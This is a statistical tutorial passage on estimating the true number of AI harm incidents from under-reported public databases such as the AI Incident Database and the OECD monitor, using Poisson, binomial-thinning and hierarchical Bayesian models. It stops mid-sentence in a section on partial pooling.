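# Estimating the true number of AI harm incidents from under-reported databases

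## What AI incident databases record and what they miss

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm, such as a driverless car hitting a cyclist, police arresting the wrong person after a false facial-recognition match, or a fraudster phoning a victim in a cloned voice. Several organisations keep public databases of these events so that engineers, regulators and researchers can learn from them, as the aviation industry learns from crashes. The databases hold only the incidents that someone noticed, made public and passed on, so they miss an unknown number of others.

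The recorded count is the number of incidents of a given kind and period that appear in a database. The true count is the number that happened, recorded or not. The reporting rate is the probability that an incident ends up in the database. If statisticians knew this rate, they could estimate the true count by dividing the recorded count by it. When the rate is unknown, they can use a Bayesian model, which combines the recorded count with what experts believe about the reporting rate and gives a range for the true count.

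### Three public databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on human contributors and editors. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) says he began work on it in late 2018, with aviation and nuclear power as his models and early help from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which he co-founded for the purpose, now runs it. Contributors send in sources, mostly news articles. In mid-2026, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) reported a total of 5,866 submissions in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Most of these people pass on articles they happen to read rather than searching for incidents.

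An editor then decides whether the source belongs to an incident already on file or justifies a new one. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets five questions. Is there a specific event? Can the editor identify an AI system? Did that system help cause the harm, meaning that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it? Was there real harm, or a near miss in which only some outside circumstance prevented harm? Does at least one source support all of this? Editors do not rule on whether an allegation is true. By mid-2026 the AIID held 1,460 incidents.

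The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is largely automatic. An expert group at the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, develops it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm plausibly could have occurred) and everything else. The OECD does not independently verify the articles. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM in mid-2026. By the end of October, the OECD listed about 18,712 incidents and hazards combined, an increase of very roughly 30 a day.

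The third database is the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), which Longterm Wiki's *AIAAIC Repository* describes as independent and public. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) mentions it alongside AIM as a project that indexes similar public reports using other methods.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled the three databases in September 2026, removed AIM entries that did not describe an AI harm, and merged records of the same event. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016. The AIID and AIAAIC together accounted for 2,872 (the study does not split that figure), and the other 6,129 came from AIM alone. Some of the 6,129 are probably duplicates, since the language model that grouped the records was told to keep doubtful pairs apart. Even so,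 the two hand-curated databases clearly lack a great many incidents that had already made the news. A reporting rate therefore applies only to the database it was calculated for.

Writers on AI harm most often quote the AIID's annual totals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. Editors keep adding incidents to past years, so a published figure may not match the AIID's latest one, as Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) notes. The previous edition of the Stanford survey, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), also gives 233 for 2024, so the newer edition seems to compare a 2024 total from early 2025 with a 2025 total from early 2026. That comparison is reasonable for measuring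 growth, since editors had about the same time to add incidents for each year, but 233 may well be below the number the AIID now lists for 2024.

TechRound (2026) reports a second figure for 2025, a count of 346 that the news site Cybernews made from the AIID's entries. A different download date could by itself explain the difference of 16 between the two figures. The date on a record can also fall well after the harm began. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the median delay was 117 days, and for a quarter of the incidents it was 485 days or more. Some harms that began in 2025 will therefore be recorded under 2026. Anyone who models these counts needs to use a single download and record its date.

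### From a harm to a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe entry into an incident database as a funnel with a series of filters. According to TechRound, one of the AIID's 2025 cases concerns a woman in Florida who lost $15,000 after hearing a fake version of her daughter's voice. If a second woman lost the same sum to the same trick, her case would also have to pass through those filters before it was recorded as an incident.

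She has to notice the harm, and she will as soon as her real daughter calls. With other harms, nothing alerts the victim in this way. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No applicant has the means to pursue the matter, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone identifying the pattern.

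The victim, or someone she talks to, also has to recognise that AI was involved. A good voice clone sounds like a person, so she may decide that an accomplice imitated her daughter. Even reporters who know that AI played a part often cannot identify the developer. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), an article in TIME, found that more than a third of the AIID's incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AIID, told the magazine that when a scam circulates on Facebook or Instagram, coverage implicates Meta but leaves out the tools used to produce it.

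The person harmed must then tell somebody, such as her bank, the police or a journalist, and embarrassment may stop her. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet, which McGregor traces to liability law. A firm's own written account of a harm can be used as evidence against it in court, so the organisations that understand AI failures best are the most reluctant to document them. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file with the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them (1.7%) in their filings. Reporting laws in the European Union and California help little because they cover only the most serious cases.

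Even if she talks to a journalist, the story may not run, because a town's fortieth cloned-daughter fraud is probably not news the way the first was. Mengesha and colleagues think harms are most likely to get into a database if they are sudden, dramatic, novel and obviously involve AI, and if the victims are vocal and speak English. Atherton told TIME that journalists cover only a subset of real incidents, and that all the reporting in the world amounts to "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms".

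Even after a story is published, someone must submit it to the AIID, and Atherton says that not every story is submitted. A small group of regular contributors supplies most of the database's material, and these contributors can easily miss an article in a local paper or in Portuguese. AIM does not need submissions because its feed gathers articles automatically, but an event still needs an AI-related tag to enter the feed.

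Last comes the editor. A story with a victim, a loss and a cloned voice would pass. Atherton and McGregor's guide normally keeps out model errors that nobody acted on, general criticism of a product, and service outages without serious consequences. It also treats a study that reports a pattern, without identifiable events, as an "issue" and not an incident. A survey showing that thousands of people had lost money to cloned voices would thus add nothing to the incident count. (Errors in the other direction exist too: duplicate entries, and entries that blend many cases into one story, complicate any count.)

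Losses at these six steps compound. In a hypothetical case where 70% of harms survive each step, about 12% (0.7⁶) reach the database. If only 10% survive one of the steps and the other rates stay the same, less than 2% do. Two kinds of harm that differ at only one step can therefore have very different reporting rates, so a single correction factor for all AI incidents would be badly wrong for many of them. Atherton and McGregor caution researchers against treating the AIID as a census or taking a lack of records for a country or sector as a lack of incidents.

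### Why a recorded count rises

The recorded count can go up because people use AI more, because each use does more harm, or because more of the harm gets reported. Mengesha and colleagues stress that a raw count mixes all three. On average,

recorded count = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × reporting rate.

The amount of use is often called exposure, a term from epidemiology. Exposure multiplied by harm per use gives the expected true count. The AIID's 55% rise from 2024 to 2025 could mean that each use of AI became 55% more harmful while use and reporting stayed the same. It could also mean that use doubled, harm per use fell by a third, and the reporting rate rose by a sixth, because 2 × 2/3 × 7/6 is also about 1.55. The annual totals fit both explanations, even though AI became more dangerous to use in the first and safer in the second.

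Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations US users had with chatbots while seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. Between 2024 and 2025, the total rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and the number of harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Harmful conversations therefore grew by a factor of 1.7, while their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%. These figures are rough because they extend OpenAI's statistics for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. Over the same two years, the matching cases of individual people in the AIID rose from two to six. The AIID mostly records cases in which somebody was physically harmed, so the two series do not measure quite the same thing. Still, a reader who had only the AIID would have seen cases triple and might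 have concluded that chatbots were getting worse.

Atherton told TIME that greater media scrutiny explains part of the AIID's growth. The OECD says AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention, although they have fallen as a share of all AI news. Stanford HAI notes that the AIID and AIM both show a sharp increase. Their agreement is weaker evidence of a real rise in incidents than it appears, because both databases rely largely on journalism and a surge in AI coverage would raise both counts.

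### The probability needed, in one example

An example about voice-clone frauds in one city in one year can introduce the few ideas from probability that the later modelling uses. All its numbers are invented.

Suppose that such a city can expect 10 frauds a year. This expected number is the incident rate, written λ. The true count, y, will vary around it by chance. If frauds occur independently of one another, y follows a Poisson distribution, which gives each possible count the probability

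P(y) = e^(−λ) λ^y / y!

With λ = 10, the probability of exactly 10 frauds is 12.5%, and that of exactly 20 is only 0.2%.

Each fraud then either gets into the database or does not. Let the reporting rate, π, be 0.3, and let each fraud get in independently of the rest. The recorded count, z, then follows a binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in a fixed number of independent tries:

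P(z given y) = [y! / (z! (y − z)!)] π^z (1 − π)^(y − z)

If 10 frauds happened, the probability that exactly 5 are on record is 10.3%.

Suppose an analyst finds 5 fraud records in the database and wants to estimate y, the true number of frauds. The analyst's prior, or beliefs about y before seeing the data, is the set of Poisson probabilities above. Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior, the beliefs after seeing the data. The analyst multiplies the prior probability of each y by the probability that y frauds would produce 5 records, then divides each product by the sum of the products over all values of y, so that the results add up to 100%.

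| True count y | Prior | Chance of 5 records | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.3% | 4.7% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| 12 | 9.5% | 15.8% | 14.9% |
| 15 | 3.5% | 20.6% | 7.1% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 17.9% | 0.3% |

The analyst expected three records (30% of 10) but found five, so the posterior shifts upwards, to a mean of 12. A true count of 20 remains improbable, even though it would explain five records fairly well, because the prior gave it almost no weight. Given the model, the prior and the data, there is a 94% probability that the true count lies between 8 and 17, which makes this range a 94% credible interval. Under the prior alone, the 94% interval was 5 to 16.

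The example treated the reporting rate of 0.3 as known. For real incidents the rate is uncertain and needs its own prior, which statisticians usually set using log-odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event with probability π are π / (1 − π), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For π = 0.3 the log-odds are ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85. A probability of 50% corresponds to 0, 10% to −2.2, and 1% to −4.6. Log-odds can take any value, so an analyst can add an effect for heavier press coverage, for example, and the resulting probability will still be between 0 and 1. The change in probability depends on the starting rate. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a reporting rate of 30% to 54%, but a rate of 3% to only about 8%.

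## Deciding which events to count

The voice-clone example began with a definite question: how many frauds took place in one city in one year? The question "How many AI incidents happened in 2025?" has no answer until someone specifies the event, the unit, the population and the period. If a translation app shows 5,000 people the same offensive mistranslation, that counts as one incident or 5,000, depending on the unit.

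The databases define an incident differently, so their definitions do not settle which events to count. The AIID's definition covers near harms as well as harms, and the OECD's extends to breaches of intellectual property rights. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, quote the AIAAIC's definition of an incident as an event "that becomes public". A harm that stays hidden is not an incident under that definition, so the definition cannot be used to estimate hidden harms.

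### A question in four parts

Mengesha and colleagues propose a template called SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. The analyst fills in four blanks: among these subjects, exposed in this way, how many of these harms occur per period? Their question about chatbots and self-harm, whose results appeared earlier, breaks down as follows:

- Subject: conversations between US users and chatbots.
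- Opportunity: the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
- Risk event: the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.
- Timeframe: one calendar year.

The subject and opportunity together define the exposure, and the risk event defines the true count, y. The subject could also be people, in which case the risk event might be a suicide attempt. Either choice of subject is valid, but they lead to different answers and need different data.

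A question can also be too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of teenagers who die by suicide with a chatbot's help. Few records would fit that description completely, but many would fit partially because the victim was an adult or survived. In their view, an analyst who finds far more partial matches than full ones should consider a broader question.

### One harm, several counts

Mengesha and colleagues found the recorded count for the chatbot question by having a language model compare each AIID record with the question. Since one record can cover many harmful events, the model also estimated a range for the number of events in each. For 2024, it found two matching records, both of individual suicides, and a harm count of two. For 2025, it found 12 matching records and a harm count between 10,014 and 110,025.

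Only six of the 12 were about an individual's suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three described safety tests in which chatbots had given harmful replies. The remaining three were composites, meaning records that combine many cases, or a general pattern, into one story. One reported a warning from the American Psychological Association about Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented personas. Another covered an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the third covered an assessment of personas that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms. The last two account for almost all of the jump from two to more than 10,000. The OpenAI figure counts users who were at risk rather than users who were harmed, and many of them may have received a good reply.

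No source gives the true count, so the team built an estimate from partial ones:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users (140 million in January 2024, about 850 million in December 2025) and filled the gaps between published figures with straight lines.
2. They assumed that 18% of these users were in the United States, and scaled up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots. This gave 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots at the start of the two years and 243 million at the end.
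3. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to every chatbot and every week, this gave the 4 million and 12 million conversations mentioned earlier.
4. From OpenAI's published evaluations, they estimated that 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave the 2.4 million and 4 million harmful ones.

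The team allowed for a factor-of-two error in either direction, but the error could be larger. The calculation applies the 0.15% figure from October 2025 to months as far back as January 2024. That figure also counts users per week, so someone who has five such conversations in a week counts once, while a single conversation that runs for three weeks counts three times. OpenAI evaluated replies in "challenging" conversations, and chatbots probably do better in ordinary ones.

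Dividing a recorded count by a true count gives an implied reporting rate. The table shows several ways of calculating this rate for 2025. The 600 in the last row is invented because nobody knows the real number.

| What the analyst counts | On record | True count | Implied reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual cases, against harmful conversations | 6 | 4 million | 0.00015% |
| All matching records, against harmful conversations | 12 | 4 million | 0.0003% |
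| Lower harm count, against harmful conversations | 10,014 | 4 million | 0.25% |
| Upper harm count, against harmful conversations | 110,025 | 4 million | 2.8% |
| People who came to harm, against the same | 6 | 600 (invented) | 1% |

The highest rate is about 18,000 times the lowest, although every row draws on the same 12 records. The first row divides people by conversations. The third and fourth rest mainly on composites, which do not document particular conversations. Only the last row uses the same unit in the numerator and denominator, but its true count is missing. That row is still the right starting point for an estimate, because the AIID records harmed people more or less one at a time. To estimate the number of harmful conversations, Mengesha and colleagues recommend using surveys and company data instead.

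Other harms raise the same difficulty. Six AIID records of wrongful arrests after false facial-recognition matches in 2024 gave a harm count of 15 to 71. Twenty-one records of deepfake investment scams in 2025 gave a count of 23 to 970,166.

### What the model needs from each record

Statisticians call the recording step in the voice-clone example binomial thinning. It requires that each event has at most one record and that every record describes a real event of the kind being counted, so the recorded count, z, can never exceed y.

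Duplicate records can distort the estimate in two ways. First, they can make the model exclude the correct answer. With five fraud records, the model gave any true count below five a probability of zero, which would have been wrong if two of the records had described the same fraud and only four frauds had occurred. Second, an analyst who divides by a reporting rate of 1% adds 100 events to the estimate for every duplicate left in the data. Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database with some double counting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most harms, because so many go unreported. That is fair for a lower bound, but it does not justify leaving duplicates in a count that will be scaled up.

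Composites and duplicates can outnumber usable records. When the same team searched AIM for the chatbot question, they found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed the composites and duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

### Cleaning the records

Duplicates often come from confusing incidents with reports, the AIID's term for the source documents attached to them. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used a snapshot with 3,805 reports of 815 incidents, so counting reports would have inflated the total by a factor of 4.7. In AIM, the OECD adds articles to an event for only four days, and it warns that later ones will probably become separate events. A crash, the lawsuit over it and the verdict could therefore appear as three incidents. Some overlap is deliberate, since Atherton and McGregor let editors keep a record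 of a whole campaign alongside records of the incidents within it.

The rule is to merge records that describe the same harm to the same victim on the same occasion, and to drop a campaign record if its component incidents have their own records. Harm to a second person by the same system in the same way counts as a new event. Software can help find records to merge, but a person should make the final decision. Russo and colleagues ranked existing incidents by how closely their text resembled a new report, and the right incident was among the top three for 98% of test reports. But every test report belonged to an incident already on file, so the test did not measure how well the method recognises a new event.

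Composites need a different rule because they may contain real events. Paeth and colleagues discuss an AIID record of a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes. They also discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm helped to produce false fraud accusations against many families over a period with no clear start or end. If the sources identify the individual cases, the analyst can split the record and count each case that fits the question. Otherwise the analyst should remove the composite from z, though its total may still be useful as separate evidence about y. The reporting rate is then the probability that an event becomes individually identifiable in the database, so a victim who appears only in a statistic counts as unrecorded.

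Alleged harms also need a rule, since the AIID's editors do not judge them. The true count has to consist of events that happened rather than allegations, because nobody has publicly alleged the hidden cases. A workable rule is to mark each record as confirmed (for example, by a court, a regulator or the company), uncontested, disputed or refuted. The main count includes confirmed and uncontested cases, and a second count adds disputed cases to show how much they change the total. Both counts exclude refuted cases.

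The analyst also has to decide whether to count near harms. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a bank employee who stops a victim from sending money to a voice-clone scammer. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down is usually not a near harm, because its safeguard worked as designed. Near harms probably reach the news less often than harms, so the analyst should either count them separately, with their own reporting rate, or exclude them. AIM's hazards are not a substitute, because that category is much broader. AIM also gives each event the label that most of its articles received, so a real injury could be labeled a hazard if most of the coverage was about future dangers. The analyst should therefore search the hazards for mislabeled incidents.

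Finally, some records may not be AI incidents. Agarwal and Nene judged that three of six AIAAIC entries from 2024 might not qualify, depending on the definition. One was about scientific journals that had published papers with AI-written introductions. Six entries, all labelled "Global", are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they show why someone has to read the records.

People also disagree about which records count. Mengesha and colleagues had several people judge whether records matched two of their questions, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Pairs of people averaged 0.56 on injuries involving driverless cars and 0.68 on chatbots. The language model agreed with people slightly better than they agreed with one another (0.69 and 0.81), but this is weak evidence because each question had only three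 or four human raters. For a taxonomy of harms hosted by the AI Incident Database, two annotators classify each incident independently and others review their work, but mistakes still happen, according to the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page.

Two people should code every candidate record separately, and a third should settle disagreements. They should also check a random sample of the records that the search rejected, because checking only the accepted records would find false entries but not the genuine cases that the search missed.

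### Records that have not arrived yet

A count for a recent month is too low because many of its incidents will only be reported later. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, measured the delay from incident to report for two kinds of AIID incident. The mean delay was 170 days for driverless cars. For deepfakes after 2021, the median was one day and the mean was 17 days, with 97.7% of incidents reported within four months. Deepfake incidents before 2019 often took years to be reported.

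The usual correction, nowcasting, divides the count so far by F, the share of eventual records that arrive within a given time. If F is 0.2 after one month and the database holds four records for the latest month, the corrected count is 4/0.2 = 20. Abraham and colleagues adjusted the last six months for cars and the last four for deepfakes, and raised the latest month's deepfake count by up to a factor of five. At a factor of five, one extra record adds five to the corrected count, so leaving out the latest months is often wiser. Mengesha and colleagues leave out the last three months, which is probably enough for deepfakes but too few for cars.

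An analyst who does keep recent months can leave z at 4 and replace π in the binomial formula with π × F, the probability that an event is already on record. Here π is the probability that an event is ever recorded, and F is the probability that an event that will eventually be recorded has been recorded by now. The analyst should not enter the corrected 20 as if it were a real count, because that would hide the uncertainty that comes with having only four records.

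Published delays are probably too short. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use an article's publication date as the incident date when they have nothing better, which makes the delay look like zero. Recent incidents can show only short delays, because reports with longer delays have not arrived yet. Abraham and colleagues also excluded delays of more than five years. If the parameters of the curve they fitted to the car delays are in log days, about one record in six is still missing after six months, when their correction stops.

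Old copies of the database give a more direct measure. The AIID publishes weekly snapshots, so an analyst can count how many incidents from March 2024 were on file that April, that September and a year later. This also captures the time an article waits before somebody submits it and an editor approves it.

### Writing the specification first

Each of these decisions changes the count, and an analyst who makes them after seeing the results can unintentionally bias the count towards a preferred answer. The remedy is to write the decisions down beforehand. The specification below is an invented example for voice-clone fraud.

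| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Question | Among US residents who receive a call or message in a cloned voice, how many lose money as a result in 2025? |
| Unit | One victim of one scam. Several payments to the same scammers count once. |
| Date | The day of the first payment, or else the earliest date that a source supports. |
| Data | The AIID only, from a saved snapshot dated 1 December 2026. |
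| Evidence | A source describes the loss and gives a reason to think the voice was synthetic. Disputed cases go into a second count. |
| Left out | Attempts that failed, general warnings, survey results, and totals without identifiable victims. |
| Duplicates | Merge records with the same victim, place and date. Compare each record with the five most similar ones. |
| Coding | Two people work separately and a third settles disagreements. They also check 100 randomly chosen rejected records. |
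| Delay | Every case has had at least 11 months to appear. Earlier snapshots supply F for the rest. |
| No estimate | State in advance how wide a range would be too wide to publish. |
| Changes | Log each later change with its date and reason, and publish the original count next to the new one. |

The coders should test the rules on the 2024 records before opening the 2025 records. They will find cases that nobody foresaw, such as a couple who lost money from a joint account, and can still change the rules without knowing how the change will affect the final count.

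## Building the reporting model

After the coders finish, the analyst has a recorded count for each kind of harm in each year. The voice-clone example used a known incident rate and a known reporting rate to get from one such count to a range for the true count. A real analysis has to estimate both rates, for many kinds of harm at once. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2019) describes a model that does this and applies it to tuberculosis in Brazil. Nobody seems to have published an application of the model to an AI incident database, so the numbers in the AI examples below are invented unless a source is given.

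### The four equations

The model works on strata. A stratum is one cell of the data, such as deepfake fraud in 2025, with its own incident rate and its own reporting rate. Each stratum has four equations, in which ~ means "follows the distribution":

y ~ Poisson(λ)

log λ = α0 + α1x1 + α2x2 + … + random effects

z given y ~ Binomial(y, π)

log[π / (1 − π)] = β0 + β1w1 + β2w2 + … + random effects

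The Poisson and binomial lines come from the voice-clone example. The other two lines account for differences in λ and π between strata. The x's and w's are covariates, measured quantities that help explain how much harm happens (the x's) and how much of it gets recorded (the w's). The analyst estimates the α's and β's, which are the sizes of the covariates' effects. Random effects are differences between strata that no covariate explains. The model assumes they vary around zero, usually in a normal distribution whose spread the analyst also estimates.

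The analyst first subtracts the average from each covariate, so β0 is the log-odds of reporting in a stratum with average covariates and no random deviation. A β0 of −3, for example, means a reporting rate of 4.7%.

Economists call this the Pogit model, from "Poisson" and "logit" (another name for log-odds). *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) traces it to a 1993 paper by Winkelmann and Zimmermann and lists later uses in research on worker absences and traffic accidents.

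For AI incidents, each stratum could be one type of harm in one year. The main quantity on the λ side is exposure, E, which enters as log E with a coefficient of 1:

log λ = log E + α0 + α1x1 + …

Twice the use then means twice the expected incidents, all else equal. Driverless cars have a good measure of exposure. Abraham and colleagues counted 39 AIID incidents against the 23.4 million autonomous miles that companies reported to California between December 2020 and November 2024, or 1.67 per million miles. This is a rate of recorded incidents, so it already includes the reporting rate, and some of the incidents happened outside California. For deepfakes, the same team had to rely on the number of stars that users had given eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with older stars counting for less. Twice as many stars may not mean twice as much use, so the analyst should estimate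 the coefficient for a proxy like this instead of fixing it at 1.

Media attention belongs in the model for the reporting rate, π, because a harm that journalists are already writing about is more likely to reach a database. Abraham and colleagues measured attention by Google searches for "deepfake". They did not model the reporting rate separately, but in their regression, an increase of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 1.88 times as many recorded incidents. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of about 0.85 to 4.2 based on its standard error. When reporting rates are low, an effect on the log-odds is almost the same as an effect on the logarithm of the rate, so ln(1.88), or about 0.63, would be a reasonable first guess for β1.

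However, attention can also reflect how much harm occurs and how widely a tool is used. People search for deepfakes because a deepfake has just caused harm, and coverage of a tool grows along with its use. In a simulation with known true counts, Stoner and colleagues swapped the covariates for the true count with those for the reporting rate, and the estimates came out worse than with no covariates at all. They suggest leaving a covariate out if there is substantial doubt about which equation it belongs in.

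For example, suppose that in one stratum the residents of a country receive 200,000 scam calls that use cloned voices in a year. If α0 is −6 and this kind of fraud has a random effect of +0.3, then λ = 200,000 × e^(−5.7), or about 669 frauds. If β0 is −3, heavy press attention adds 0.5 and the random effect is −0.4, the log-odds are −2.9 and π is 5.2%. The database should then hold about 35 of the 669 frauds.

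### Separating recorded from unrecorded incidents

Let u = y − z be the number of unrecorded incidents. The probability of having z recorded and u unrecorded incidents is the Poisson probability that z + u incidents happen, multiplied by the binomial probability that exactly z of them get into the database:

P(z, u) = [e^(−λ) λ^(z+u) / (z+u)!] × [(z+u)! / (z! u!)] π^z (1 − π)^u

The two copies of (z+u)! cancel. Since e^(−λ) equals e^(−πλ) × e^(−(1−π)λ), the rest can be rearranged into

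P(z, u) = [e^(−πλ) (πλ)^z / z!] × [e^(−(1−π)λ) ((1−π)λ)^u / u!]

The left bracket is a Poisson probability for z with mean πλ, and the right bracket is a Poisson probability for u with mean (1 − π)λ. Neither contains the other count, so z and u are independent:

z ~ Poisson(πλ) and u ~ Poisson((1 − π)λ)

In the voice-clone example, λ was 10 and π was 0.3, so the number of unrecorded frauds follows a Poisson distribution with mean 7. Adding the 5 recorded frauds gives a posterior mean of 12, the same as the longer calculation in that example's table.

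Because the recorded and unrecorded counts are independent, an analyst who knows λ and π should expect 7 unrecorded frauds whether the database holds none, 5 or 15. In practice λ is unknown, so a high recorded count is a reason to raise the estimates of both λ and u. An analyst with almost no prior knowledge of λ will estimate a total close to z/π, which is 16.7 frauds in this case. The equation for z contains λ and π only as the product πλ, so an analyst cannot estimate the two rates separately from the recorded counts alone.

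### Counts that vary more than a Poisson allows

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, and counts with a larger variance are overdispersed. For monthly deepfake incidents in the AIID, Abraham and colleagues found a ratio of variance to mean of 1.85, after allowing for exposure, attention and time. They attribute the excess to deepfakes going viral, with a single famous case, such as the fake images of Taylor Swift in January 2024, setting off a spike. For driverless cars the ratio was only 1.2, and a more flexible distribution barely improved the fit.

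True counts can be far more erratic than records suggest. Bracher and Held (2020), in *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models*, give a formula for the variance of a thinned count, which can be rewritten as

variance-to-mean ratio of z = 1 + π × (variance-to-mean ratio of y − 1)

If the database recorded 1% of deepfake incidents, a variance-to-mean ratio of 1.85 in the recorded counts would correspond to a ratio of 86 in the true counts. At the same recording rate, the ratio of 1.2 for cars would correspond to 21. Recorded counts that look nearly Poisson are therefore weak evidence that the true counts are nearly Poisson, unless most incidents get recorded.

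The usual replacement for the Poisson is the negative binomial distribution. One way to build it is to multiply the Poisson mean λ by a random factor g, which is above 1 in a bad year and below 1 in a good one. If g follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/θ, then y has mean λ and variance λ + λ²/θ. Counts vary widely when θ is small, and their distribution approaches the Poisson as θ grows.

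Stoner and colleagues note that z is then also negative binomial, with mean πλ and the same θ. They do not give the distribution of the unrecorded count, but it follows in a few steps:

1. For a given g, the earlier result still holds, so z and u are independent Poisson counts with means πλg and (1 − π)λg.
2. Before seeing any records, the analyst believes that g follows a gamma distribution with shape θ and rate θ.
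3. After seeing z records, Bayes' rule changes this to a gamma distribution with shape θ + z and rate θ + πλ, whose mean is (θ + z) / (θ + πλ).
4. Averaging the Poisson distribution of u over this updated g gives a negative binomial with dispersion parameter θ + z and mean

expected u given z = (1 − π)λ × (θ + z) / (θ + πλ)

The unrecorded count now depends on z because both counts share the factor g. If there are unusually many records, it was probably a bad year, so more harm probably went unrecorded too. This example uses θ = 2, which matches the best fit among the values Abraham and colleagues compared for deepfakes. With λ = 10, π = 0.3 and 5 records, the expected number of unrecorded frauds rises from 7 to 9.8. The standard deviation rises from 2.6 to 4.8, so the credible interval for the true count is much wider.

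Dennis, Morgan and Ridout (2014), in *Computational Aspects of N-Mixture Models*, make the same point about dependence for animal surveys, where ecologists estimate how many animals their observers missed. They also show that, in a survey of tortoises at 118 sites in south-eastern France, the negative binomial fitted the counts much better than the Poisson, but its best estimate of the number of tortoises was infinite. A prior on the reporting rate would have kept the estimate finite, but the estimate would then have depended heavily on that prior.

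A Poisson is sometimes good enough. *Assessing the impacts of time to detection distribution assumptions* (2016) kept it for ovenbird counts because they seemed to vary less than a Poisson predicts once covariates were accounted for. For AI incidents, a sensible default is the negative binomial, or a Poisson with a separate random effect on log λ for each stratum. There is no point in using both, because with a single count per stratum we can't tell which of the two caused the extra variation.

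### Why the least reported stratum dominates

Suppose a database holds records of 90 severe cases of harm from chatbots, such as deaths, and 10 minor ones, such as a user wasting an afternoon on bad advice. Suppose also that 60% of severe cases are reported, but only 0.1% of minor ones.

| Stratum | Records | Reporting rate | Implied true count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 90 | 60% | 150 |
| Minor | 10 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
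| Both | 100 | 1.0% | 10,150 |

Minor cases make up 10% of the records but 98.5% of the true count. An analyst who applied the reporting rate for severe cases to all 100 records would estimate 167 incidents, and one who used the simple average of the two rates, about 30%, would estimate 333. The correct overall rate is just under 1%, because each stratum's rate is weighted by its true number of incidents, and most incidents are minor.

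The accuracy of the total therefore depends mainly on the estimate for minor cases. If their reporting rate is really 0.2%, the total falls by almost half, to 5,150. If the reporting rate for severe cases is 50%, the total rises by just 30. The count of 10 minor cases also has a standard deviation of about 3 from chance alone, which scales up to about 3,000 incidents. The analyst should publish the strata separately, because a total made up almost entirely of minor cases is of no use to a reader who cares about deaths.

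Unequal reporting rates also distort trends. If minor cases double the next year while severe cases and both reporting rates stay the same, the recorded count will rise by 10%, from 100 to 110, while the true count rises by 99%.

These are reasons to define strata finely enough that the incidents in each have similar chances of being recorded. Some variation within a stratum is harmless if π is the average chance over all its true incidents, including those nobody hears about. But an expert asked about "a typical deepfake fraud" may think of one that made the news and give a reporting rate that is far too high.

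### Borrowing information between strata

Fine strata contain few records, so estimating each one separately gives erratic results. Assuming that all strata share one rate is also a mistake, as the chatbot example shows. Random effects offer a compromise called partial pooling, which moves each stratum's estimate towards the average of its group, and moves it further when the stratum has less data.

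Suppose two types of harm each have twice the average number of records per unit of use, one on the basis of 100 records and the other on the basis of 2. The variance of the logarithm of a count is roughly 1 divided by the count, so it is 0.01 for the first type and 0.5 for the second. Suppose also that true differences between types have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, or a variance of 0.25. The share of its own deviation that each type keeps is then

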